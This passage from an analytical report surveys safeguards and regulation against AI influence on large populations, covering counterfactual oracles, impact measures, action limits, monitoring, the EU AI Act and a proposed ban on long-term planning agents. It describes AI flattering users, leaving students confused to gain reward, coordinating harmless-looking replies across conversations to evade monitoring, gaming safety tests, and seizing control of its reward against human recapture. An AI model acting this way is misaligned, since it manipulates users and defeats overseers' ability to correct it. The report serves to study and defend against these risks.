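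An AI that can only answer with a number from 1 to 8 also can't explain why it chose site 3. In over half of the messages sent to ChatGPT, people ask for practical guidance or for help with writing and editing, and a number is no use for most of these requests.

The guarantee weakens when people ask more questions. Ten questions with eight possible answers each allow about a billion sequences, too many for anyone to think through. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer. There is no problem if people can check the first half before they ask for the second, but if they can't judge either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The design therefore works best for questions that people can split into smaller ones, checking each answer before they ask the next.

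A short list of options doesn't prevent correlated influence either. If a billion customers ask which of eight banks to use, and the system names the same bank every time, the other seven could run out of cash.

### Predictions that nobody reads

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to prefer them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle that can phrase an answer in many ways may choose a self-fulfilling phrasing.

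Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes this incentive. In a small, random share of cases, the software hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and then rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the software switches the oracle off with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. In symbols,

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

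where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works: what happens in the actual world, where people do read the answer, no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

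Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because publication changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle published a prediction of 6, the company earned 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and would raise the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, so its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

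A warning is right to assume that nobody will act on it, even if that makes its prediction wrong. A forecast of flood damage, for example, should describe the damage that will happen if nobody acts, so that people can prevent it.

The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can later check. To find out whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to try the treatment even when the oracle's answer was hidden. Nobody could use such an oracle to decide whether to leave a husband. The design also removes the incentive to influence people, but the answers can still influence them. The honest prediction of 6, for example, still raised the company's profit.

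### Rewarding only the present conversation

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that a low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if its reward is *episodic*, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that optimizes for the state of the world many questions later might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together.

A developer could apply the same idea to an assistant by rewarding each conversation separately. A system that maximises its total reward across conversations may accept a smaller reward in one to get a larger reward in the next. For example, a tutor could gain by leaving a student slightly confused, so that the student comes back tomorrow. A system that maximises only the reward from the present conversation gains nothing by doing this, or by arranging the warehouse replies across three conversations. Bengio and colleagues also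 suggest short planning horizons to stop an AI from forming complex and dangerous plans.

Training an assistant only on short-term outcomes would make it worse at helping with anything that takes a long time, such as learning a language or giving up smoking, because its training would never take into account whether the advice worked. It also wouldn't stop an operator from telling the assistant to promote something.

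Influence can persist as a by-product even if no reward depends on it. Flattery earns reward within a single conversation, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. The obvious correction, rewarding the model for how its users are doing a month later, would create an incentive to influence what they do and report during that month.

A company can also reintroduce a long horizon when it chooses what to release. Suppose it trains ten versions of an assistant, rewards each one only for single conversations, and releases the version whose users return most often. Training didn't reward any version for making people dependent, but the company has probably picked one that makes them so.

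Rewarding an AI only for short-term results doesn't guarantee that its goals will be short-term. Bengio and colleagues describe *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour once people use the AI. An AI whose goal was long-term influence might do well on short-term rewards for as long as that served its goal.

### Predictors without goals

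Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI that has no goals in the world. Their *Scientist AI* would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. If someone asked about a job offer in another city, a chatbot would write the kind of reply that people rated highly in training, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how likely a person in that position is to be in the job a year later, and explain the estimate.

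The 2025 proposal predicts that such a system would become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation would bring the system closer to it. This is still a prediction, since the proposal is a research plan rather than a finished system.

The Scientist AI could supervise agents that book tables or run a shop, though it wouldn't do these tasks itself. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. At the scale of ChatGPT, even a very strict limit would allow some harm. If the system blocked every reply with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and its estimates were perfect, 4.5 billion daily replies could still cause up to 4,500 harmful events a day on average.

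Predictions can influence people too, as when an election forecast affects the result. Bengio and colleagues address this with a proposal similar to the counterfactual oracle, in which the system makes predictions for an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. A second copy could also withhold any prediction whose publication would have an unacceptable effect, such as swinging an election. This approach would stop the system from choosing predictions for their effects, but voters who read a forecast might still stay at home because of it.

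A predictor without goals can also help people pursue their own. An operator could ask how likely a voter is to change her mind after reading each of 12 messages, and then send the one most likely to change it. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was a predictor of this kind. So a Scientist AI might remove the danger of an AI with its own goals while giving people a better tool for influencing one another.

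### Penalties for changing the world

*Impact measures* take a different approach, which is to penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot

reward − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *s* is the state the robot has brought about, *s*′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase because the detour takes little extra effort, but a robot cook still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

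*Relative reachability* measures how far the system has put other states out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *x* in *S*, the set of all states. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the system could get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it couldn't. Suppose there are two vases, each whole or broken, which makes four states. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and the penalty is 0.75.

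Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare what the system could achieve instead of where it could go. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, this *attainable utility* measure is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*G*|) Σ |*V*(*s*′; *g*) − *V*(*s*; *g*)|,

where *G* is a set of goals other than the system's own, and *V*(*s*; *g*) is how well the system could achieve goal *g* if it started from *s*. The measure penalises gains as well as losses. It should therefore discourage an AI from winning influence over people, since influence helps with almost any goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the extra goals were random.

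The system's effects also depend on the baseline with which it compares the world. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the system gains by preventing other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such a system takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. An assistant with this baseline might discourage its users from moving house, even if they would have moved without its involvement.

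If the baseline is the world in which the system never acted, the system can reduce its penalty by undoing its own success. For example, an assistant that had helped someone stop smoking could get them to start again. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the present state with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at its last step, and follow both versions forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, both measures avoided the bad behaviour in their tests, though the researchers don't claim to have thought of every way it could go wrong.

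The tests took place in *gridworlds*, simple simulations with a few squares and objects. Both formulas need a list of possible states, knowledge of the current one, and a way to predict what could follow from it. For an assistant, the state would include the beliefs, savings and friendships of a billion people, most of which it can't observe. Osogami raises this objection to impact measures in general. But a system that understood society well enough to compute the penalty would also be much better at steering society.

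Doing nothing may not be a neutral baseline, either. If a user writes that they are planning suicide, silence could be the worst reply.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method in which weaker overseers score each action an AI proposes against a cautious alternative. The method doesn't need a model of the world, and it restrained AI agents in software tasks and text-based games. However, it relies on someone reporting whether each action did harm.

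### Limits on unsupervised action

Osogami's own proposal would limit the number of actions an AI agent can take before a human steps in. It needs only a record of what the agent has done. In the simplest version, agents may take up to *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions has very low risk.

The formal version assumes an unknown function *g* that measures how dangerous a sequence of actions *z* is, with *g*(*z*) ≤ 0 if the risk is acceptable. It also assumes that similar sequences are about equally dangerous:

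|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*₀)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z*₀),

where *d* is the distance between two sequences. Suppose experience shows that a sequence *z*₀ is safe by a margin of ε, so that *g*(*z*₀) ≤ −ε. Then for any *z* within a distance ε of it,

*g*(*z*) ≤ *g*(*z*₀) + *d*(*z*, *z*₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0,

and the risk of *z* is acceptable too. If *d* is the difference in length and ε is 1, this gives the rule about *T* and *T* − 1.

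The conclusion follows, but only from very strong assumptions. The distance between two sequences of the same length is zero, so *g* must be the same for both, even if one agent spent 1,000 actions tidying a spreadsheet and the other spent them looking for a way into a bank. The rule makes more sense if *g* stands for the most dangerous sequence of each length. But then the evidence has to cover that sequence, and a safety record from ordinary use might not.

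Osogami would count only actions with effects outside the system toward the limit, such as commands to other software or messages to people. The limit would rule out long plans that an agent carries out alone. For example, an agent could not manage a shop overnight if it had to stop for approval every 50 actions. Osogami accepts that the rule would slow the development of autonomous agents and says this is intended. He reports no experiment and lists how to make agents stop reliably at the limit as an open question.

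It is unclear when the count should restart for a chat assistant. A user replies after every message, but the assistant may be influencing that user, so the reply is a poor substitute for supervision.

The rule is weakest when many conversations run in parallel. The three replies that left the warehouse unguarded came from separate conversations, so even a limit of one action per conversation would have allowed them. For agents that work together, Osogami suggests counting their connected actions as a single structure and having the agents report their actions to one another. He says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

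Applying one limit to all conversations together would close this gap but make the assistant almost unusable. At ChatGPT's estimated traffic of about 52,000 replies a second, a joint limit of 1,000 actions would run out in a fiftieth of a second. If the limit rose by one action a day, it would take 12 million years to reach a single day's traffic. Doubling it every month would take less than three years, but this assumes that doubling the number of actions never adds much danger.

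### Truthful, short and slow replies

Developers can also instruct the assistants they already offer to use only true claims. In a study by Costello and colleagues, this instruction made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely changed how effectively it argued against them. Accurate claims can still mislead, however. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by about 5 points with the instruction and about 11 without it.

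An operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the model. GPT-5.2 shows this is possible. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. But a model that never lies can still be biased, as GPT-4o was in its accurate historical summaries.

A cap on the length and speed of the AI's replies would reduce the number of claims a person hears. Similar constraints removed the AI's lead over elite debaters in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, though they weren't testing a safeguard. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply would be a nuisance for a programmer, so a developer would probably apply the cap only to contested subjects, and would then have to detect them. Short replies might reduce accuracy only slightly, since they corrected conspiracy beliefs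 about as well as long ones in *Just the Facts*.

But the cap applies only to how persuasive an assistant can be in each conversation. An assistant no more persuasive than a champion debater could still talk with a billion people at once.

### Keeping conversations apart

A developer can also stop information from passing between conversations by removing memory, shared tools and direct messages between copies. Microsoft's five-prompt limit on Sydney was a crude version of this. In terms of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, separating conversations reduces the information a controller has about the people it is trying to steer.

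Keeping copies of a model separate doesn't affect a bias in the weights, because every copy has the same weights. The separation also may not last beyond the next training run, because a new model trained on conversations or ratings from millions of users can learn what worked on them.

Removing an assistant's memory and blocking channels between users would inconvenience people who want an assistant that knows them. They would have to explain their medical history again each time, and two friends' agents couldn't agree on a date for dinner. A developer could instead keep each user's memory and block only the channels between users. This would preserve most of the convenience, but the assistant could still influence one person over many months.

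### Comparison groups

A company can find out what a new model does to people by running a long A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new model and a similar group stays on the old one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging an oracle that recommends research projects in a similar way, by funding both its choice and a randomly chosen project and comparing the results.

Each group needs about 15.7/δ² people for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ standard deviations, and about 23.5/*p* people for the same chance of detecting that a rare event with probability *p* has become twice as common.

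| Effect of the new model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average attitude shifts by 0.034 standard deviations, as in Kalla's experiment | 13,600 |
| Average attitude shifts by 0.001 standard deviations | 16 million |
| An event that affects 1 person in 1,000 becomes twice as common | 23,500 |
| An event that affects 1 person in a million becomes twice as common | 23.5 million |
| An event that affects 1 person in a billion becomes twice as common | 23.5 billion |

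A company with 1.2 billion weekly users could keep 1% of them on the old model for a year as a comparison group of 12 million. If it could measure the attitude in everyone, it could detect an average shift of about 0.0011 standard deviations, a thirtieth of what Kalla found. No company could run the test in the last row, because it would require several times the world's population.

Companies already know how to run such tests, as Facebook did in its voting experiments and OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. But OpenAI's test measured whether people liked the new version. A test for influence would have to measure outcomes such as people's opinions, spending or whether they later regretted a decision. This would require their consent, and those who agreed might not be typical.

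Influence can spread from one person to another, as it did among friends on Facebook. If people with the new assistant repeat its claims to people with the old one, both groups change, and the difference between them understates the effect. A company could assign each assistant to whole towns instead of individuals, but it would need more people because those in the same town resemble one another. With 10,000 users per town and a correlation of 0.001 between the attitudes of users in the same town, detecting Kalla's effect would take about 150,000 people, or 15 towns, in each group instead of 13,600.

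Gradual release can also miss effects that require large numbers of users. If 1% of a bank's customers had an assistant that told them to withdraw their savings, the bank would survive. The company releasing the assistant would see the danger only if it measured withdrawals and worked out what would happen if every customer had the same assistant.

Comparison groups can also disadvantage their members. If the new model handles conversations about suicide better, the people who keep the old one go without that improvement until the test ends.

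### Monitoring replies across the population

A company can look for a shared bias by checking a random sample of its model's replies. The sample would show a slight preference for one side of a referendum, which no user could detect. If the model's replies on the subject split evenly, the share favouring one side in a sample of 10,000 will almost always be within about a percentage point of 50%. Even if only one reply in 100,000 concerned the referendum, ChatGPT would produce 45,000 such replies a day, enough for such a sample.

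Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude shows that this kind of counting is practical, as do OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. But both used automatic classifiers, which make mistakes, to look for problems that the researchers had named in advance. Monitoring individual replies this way would have missed the warehouse plot, because each reply was harmless.

Measuring bias also requires a standard of neutrality, and it is unclear whether an even split is neutral when the evidence favours one side. A company can partly avoid this question by comparing each model with the previous one and investigating any sudden change, but this would miss a bias that both models share.

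Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and it can create some of the danger it is meant to prevent, because the collected conversations would help anyone with access to them steer people. Asking the model standard questions would reveal some biases without using anyone's conversations, but it would miss biases that depend on a user's history, such as the slight lean towards a user's own party in the Princeton study.

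### A choice of models

If people use several assistants with different biases, some of the biases cancel out. Suppose *k* models have equal numbers of users, each model has a bias of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two models' biases is *c*. Then

typical shift in average opinion = σ√(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*).

With four models whose biases are independent, the typical shift is half as large as with one. If the correlation between their biases is 0.5, the shift is 79% as large as with one, and adding more models could never reduce it below 71%. Models that learned from the same text may well have correlated biases, as the audits that used questions about China suggest.

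Models from different developers can behave very differently. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, all except GPT-5.2 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Users therefore had an alternative, but someone who picked one of the four at random would probably have chosen a model that could be told to mislead them. Competition might also make the problem worse, because users sometimes give higher ratings to conversations that distort their beliefs, and a company that refuses to flatter users could lose them to a competitor that flatters them.

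Having more models does little to reduce rare harms. If four assistants each trigger a severe reaction in one user in a billion, the expected number of cases is the same as if a single such assistant served everyone. Having more models can also make a shared fault harder to correct. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because it alone controlled the model. If several companies' models had had the same fault, each company would have had to notice the problem and decide to fix it.

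## What does this imply for regulation?

Many of the safeguards in the previous section would make an assistant slower, less personal or less popular, so the only company to adopt them could lose users to competitors. A law can impose the same requirement on every company. Existing laws depend on how an AI system behaves, how capable it is, how many people use it, or what its provider tells users. Some researchers also want governments to ban certain systems.

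The table shows how well each kind of rule covers influence that an operator or user directs, influence that nobody intended, and influence that serves the system's own goals.

| What the rule depends on | Main example | Directed by a person | Unintended | The system's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes, if it causes significant harm | In part | In principle, but hard to prove |
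| Capability | EU duties for the most capable models | Yes | Poorly | Yes, as "loss of control" |
| Reach | EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Disclosure | Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Poorly | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Permission to build | Proposed ban on long-term planning agents | No | No | Yes |

### Conduct

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if several conditions hold together:

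- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

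If an operator tells its assistant to sell a worthless cancer remedy by inventing trial results, the ban applies, because the technique is deceptive and a customer might give up real treatment. The ban doesn't apply to the shop whose assistant recommends the shop's own paint, because ordinary advertising is lawful and the wrong paint does nobody significant harm.

The Act is harder to apply to elections. Its preamble mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. A voter who switches candidates because of a chatbot's lie hasn't obviously suffered any of these, even if a million others switched for the same reason. The Act also classes AI intended to influence votes as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But those duties don't apply until December 2027, and a general assistant isn't *intended* to influence votes.

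The ban only partly covers unintended influence. The word "effect" means that nobody needs to have aimed to distort behaviour, and the preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the technique still has to be subliminal, or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and OpenAI didn't purposefully make GPT-4o flatter its users. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that the ban includes systems that learn to manipulate during training without anybody intending it, but no court has yet decided how far that goes.

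On that reading, the ban could also cover a system that manipulated people for its own ends, but the manipulation would be hard to prove. In the warehouse example, every reply was true and sensible, so an investigator would find no deceptive technique in any of them.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The paper also describes enforcement as highly fragmented. A national authority that receives one complaint about one conversation would struggle to notice that the same thing is happening in 26 other countries.

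California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those that only handle customer service. Companies that operate these chatbots must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

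SB 243 deals mainly with unintended influence, and a claimant doesn't have to show that the company meant to harm anyone. But the law covers only the harms it lists. A chatbot that slowly turned its adult users against their families, without mentioning self-harm, could comply with every provision.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making emotional dependence or control over users' psychology a design goal. Under the draft, users would also see a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

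Unlike the EU ban, the draft didn't require significant harm, so it could cover a chatbot that talked a lonely user into subscribing for one more month. But officials would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and the draft also banned content that endangers national security or national honour. A rule this broad can give the state more control over what users read, even while it protects them from companies.

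### Capability

Capability rules can require precautions before a model's release because they apply to what it could do, whereas conduct rules generally apply after a system has influenced somebody.

The AI Act gives extra duties to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A model presumably belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

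*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text. For Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion fragments, Osogami calculates about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold.

Llama 3.1-8B was trained on about the same amount of text, so by the formula its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues trained it to be as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of persuasiveness, though a model running on someone's laptop also lacks the audience it would need for its persuasiveness to matter.

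Osogami's main objection is that training compute also underestimates the ability of agents that do much of their reasoning during use. He thinks regulators would do badly to count that computation instead, partly because researchers know less about how ability grows with it than with training compute. Several operators can also run copies of an agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, and an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. If an agent keeps learning, there may be no clear line between training and use. Osogami also reports criticism that thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are arbitrary, though he accepts that nobody has a better way to assess extinction risk from current models.

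An EU code of practice from July 2025 describes what an assessment of systemic risk should include. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

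This definition fits an operator that wants to swing a referendum, and "loss of control" covers a system that pursues its own goals. Neither adequately describes the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which distorted many people's judgement without any strategy.

Companies also set their own thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which commits the company to extra precautions when a model becomes dangerously capable. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Because the threshold is defined in terms of misuse, it covers only influence that a person directs.

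OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the April 2025 revision. It now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

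The evidence since then supports part of this reasoning. Most of the persuasive effect fades, and researchers have found little sign of a large effect in real campaigns. But researchers can measure persuasion, and the last criterion excludes almost any influence that builds up gradually. If a model shifted opinion by a tenth of a point a month for three years, the effect would never be instantaneous. The company could say at every stage that there was still time to correct it, but a correction made after an election would come too late to change the result.

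The decision had less practical effect in Europe because OpenAI signed the EU code three months later, accepting a duty to assess a risk its own framework no longer tracked.

### Reach

A slight bias matters more if a billion people encounter it, so it makes sense for some duties to depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, which came into force in 2022 and mainly concerns social media, online shops and search engines, works this way. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can face the law's strictest obligations.

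On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot subject to the obligations that come with that designation (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*), up from 120.4 million the previous autumn.

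The difficulty in applying the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT was how to classify it, not how many users it had. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and it wasn't obvious that this included a service that writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it did, because the law should classify a service by what it does. The Commission reached the same conclusion and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

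According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors will check its work, and approved outside researchers can request data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

These duties don't yet apply. OpenAI has four months from the date of notification. That period ends at the end of December 2026 according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), or in January 2027 according to Mondaq. So nobody can yet say how thorough the first risk assessment will be.

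It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people use the chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not private messaging. But the law requires companies to assess "related systems", and the model that writes ChatGPT's search results also writes its other answers, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function.

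That point matters a great deal. Someone who asks ChatGPT for today's mortgage rates uses its search function. If they then ask whether to leave their husband, ChatGPT can answer without searching, and Sharma and colleagues found the greatest potential for disempowerment in this kind of conversation.

Of the rules in force or about to apply, this one covers unintended influence best, because it requires the company to look for risks in the design and operation of its service, whatever their cause. Access to data could matter more than the fines. Approved researchers could ask for the data behind OpenAI's estimates of its users' distress, which outsiders have been unable to check. Other researchers can get only public data, which includes very little about private conversations.

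The designation will also make some directed influence visible. OpenAI recently announced that ads would run in ChatGPT across Europe, and it will now have to keep a public archive of them. But the archive wouldn't show whether somebody had written a preference into the model's standing instructions.

A user threshold applied to each service separately can miss a model that many services use. If 20 companies each offered an assistant with 10 million EU users, and all 20 used the same model, a bias in its weights could affect up to 200 million people, even though each assistant would be well below the 45 million threshold.

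The AI Act partly fills this gap, because it applies to models. Its Annex XIII lists criteria by which the Commission can class a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ operations. One criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold. Another is high impact on the EU market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

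Chinese rules can set much lower thresholds than the EU's 45 million users. The draft on human-like services required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A low threshold lets regulators detect problems earlier, but it also burdens companies that could never influence a whole country. In China, the assessment also gives the authorities an early say over a service's content.

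### Labels

The easiest rule to follow is to tell people they are talking to an AI. The AI Act has required this since August 2026, unless the fact is already obvious, and SB 243 requires it for companion chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human.

In the *PNAS Nexus* paper *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether such labels make people harder to persuade. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they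 thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

The experiment used a single written message, and its label called the AI an "expert", which might have added to the AI's authority. A plainer label might reduce the message's persuasive effect slightly more. But the result fits the experiments in which voters knew they were arguing with an AI and still changed their minds. It also makes sense if people are responding to the facts in a message, since a label doesn't change those facts.

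AI labels are still useful, because people are entitled to know whether they are befriending a person or an AI. But people need different information to protect themselves from influence. They already know ChatGPT is an AI when they open it, but customers asking a shop's assistant about paint don't know that the shop has told it to recommend its own brand. A notice about who has instructed the assistant, and on which subjects, might make people more cautious, as the suspicion of partisan bias seems to have done in the experiment on economic misconceptions.

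Even that notice would cover only influence that someone had deliberately directed. A company can't disclose a bias it hasn't found, and if the system had a goal of its own, disclosure would depend on the system reporting that goal honestly.

### A ban on building long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't let anyone build a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent with its own goals, because nobody can safely test one. The paper appeared in *Science*, and its coauthors include Stuart Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

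Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. It starts from *reinforcement learning*, a method of training in which a system receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Suppose a manager rewards an agent by pressing a button. The agent can earn reward by doing good work, or it can take control of the button. Cohen and two co-authors had argued in an earlier paper that an advanced agent would probably choose the button if several assumptions held:

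- It can think up and test explanations of the world at least as well as people can.
- It acts rationally when it is uncertain, and gathers information whenever that is worth the cost.
- It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would bring a high reward.
- Experimenting with that source isn't extremely costly.
- Some course of action would let it succeed.

Once the agent controlled the button, its main remaining incentive would be to stop anyone from taking it back. The risk of losing the button would never fall to zero, and the agent could always reduce it a little further by using more energy and resources. In Cohen's view, human extinction could follow as a side effect of this.

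A simple calculation shows why the length of the plan matters. Let the highest possible reward be 1 a day, and let *r* be the average reward the agent gets under human control. Taking control would use up *t* days without any reward, and would then bring 1 a day if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the agent cares about the next *H* days, and *q* is the probability of success, taking control pays when

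*q*(*H* − *t*) > *rH*.

The table uses an *r* of 0.8 and a *t* of 100.

| Days the agent cares about | Chance of success at which taking control pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | Never |
| 365 | Never |
| 1,000 | Above 89% |
| 3,650 | Above 82% |

The agent with a one-month horizon behaves well however clever it is, while the agent with a ten-year horizon behaves well only until it is fairly sure of winning. Regular contact with a billion people could raise the second agent's chance of winning, since it could look for helpers among them.

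Cohen argues against testing whether an agent would seize control, because the tester has to give it an opportunity to do so. The agent might take a real opportunity, and if it recognises a fake one, it has every reason to behave well so that it passes and is released. Cohen expects fake opportunities to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years and through hundreds of published papers, and then to fail on the first agent that recognises them.

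This problem is more serious than the statistical limit on testing. A developer can partly overcome that limit by running more tests, but only if the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues therefore want a ban on building these agents above a certain level of capability, and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The paper's library abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen described how a regulator might decide which systems the ban covers. Experts would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, and estimate how much computation it would take to train one with those abilities. Systems trained with far less would be exempt. So would systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks they would be no more capable than the people they imitate. Governments should relax the ban if researchers find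 a way to verify that such an agent is safe.

The 2024 paper proposing the ban does not describe any system of that time as dangerous in this way. The ban also would not cover the other kinds of influence. It would not have prevented GPT-4o from flattering users, and an operator could still use a permitted chatbot for propaganda.

### Objections to the ban

Some critics reject the premise about reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system need not seek it. A dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy fetching sticks for its own sake. Cohen's argument requires only that nobody can tell which agents seek reward, not that all of them do. He accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody knows how to make them.

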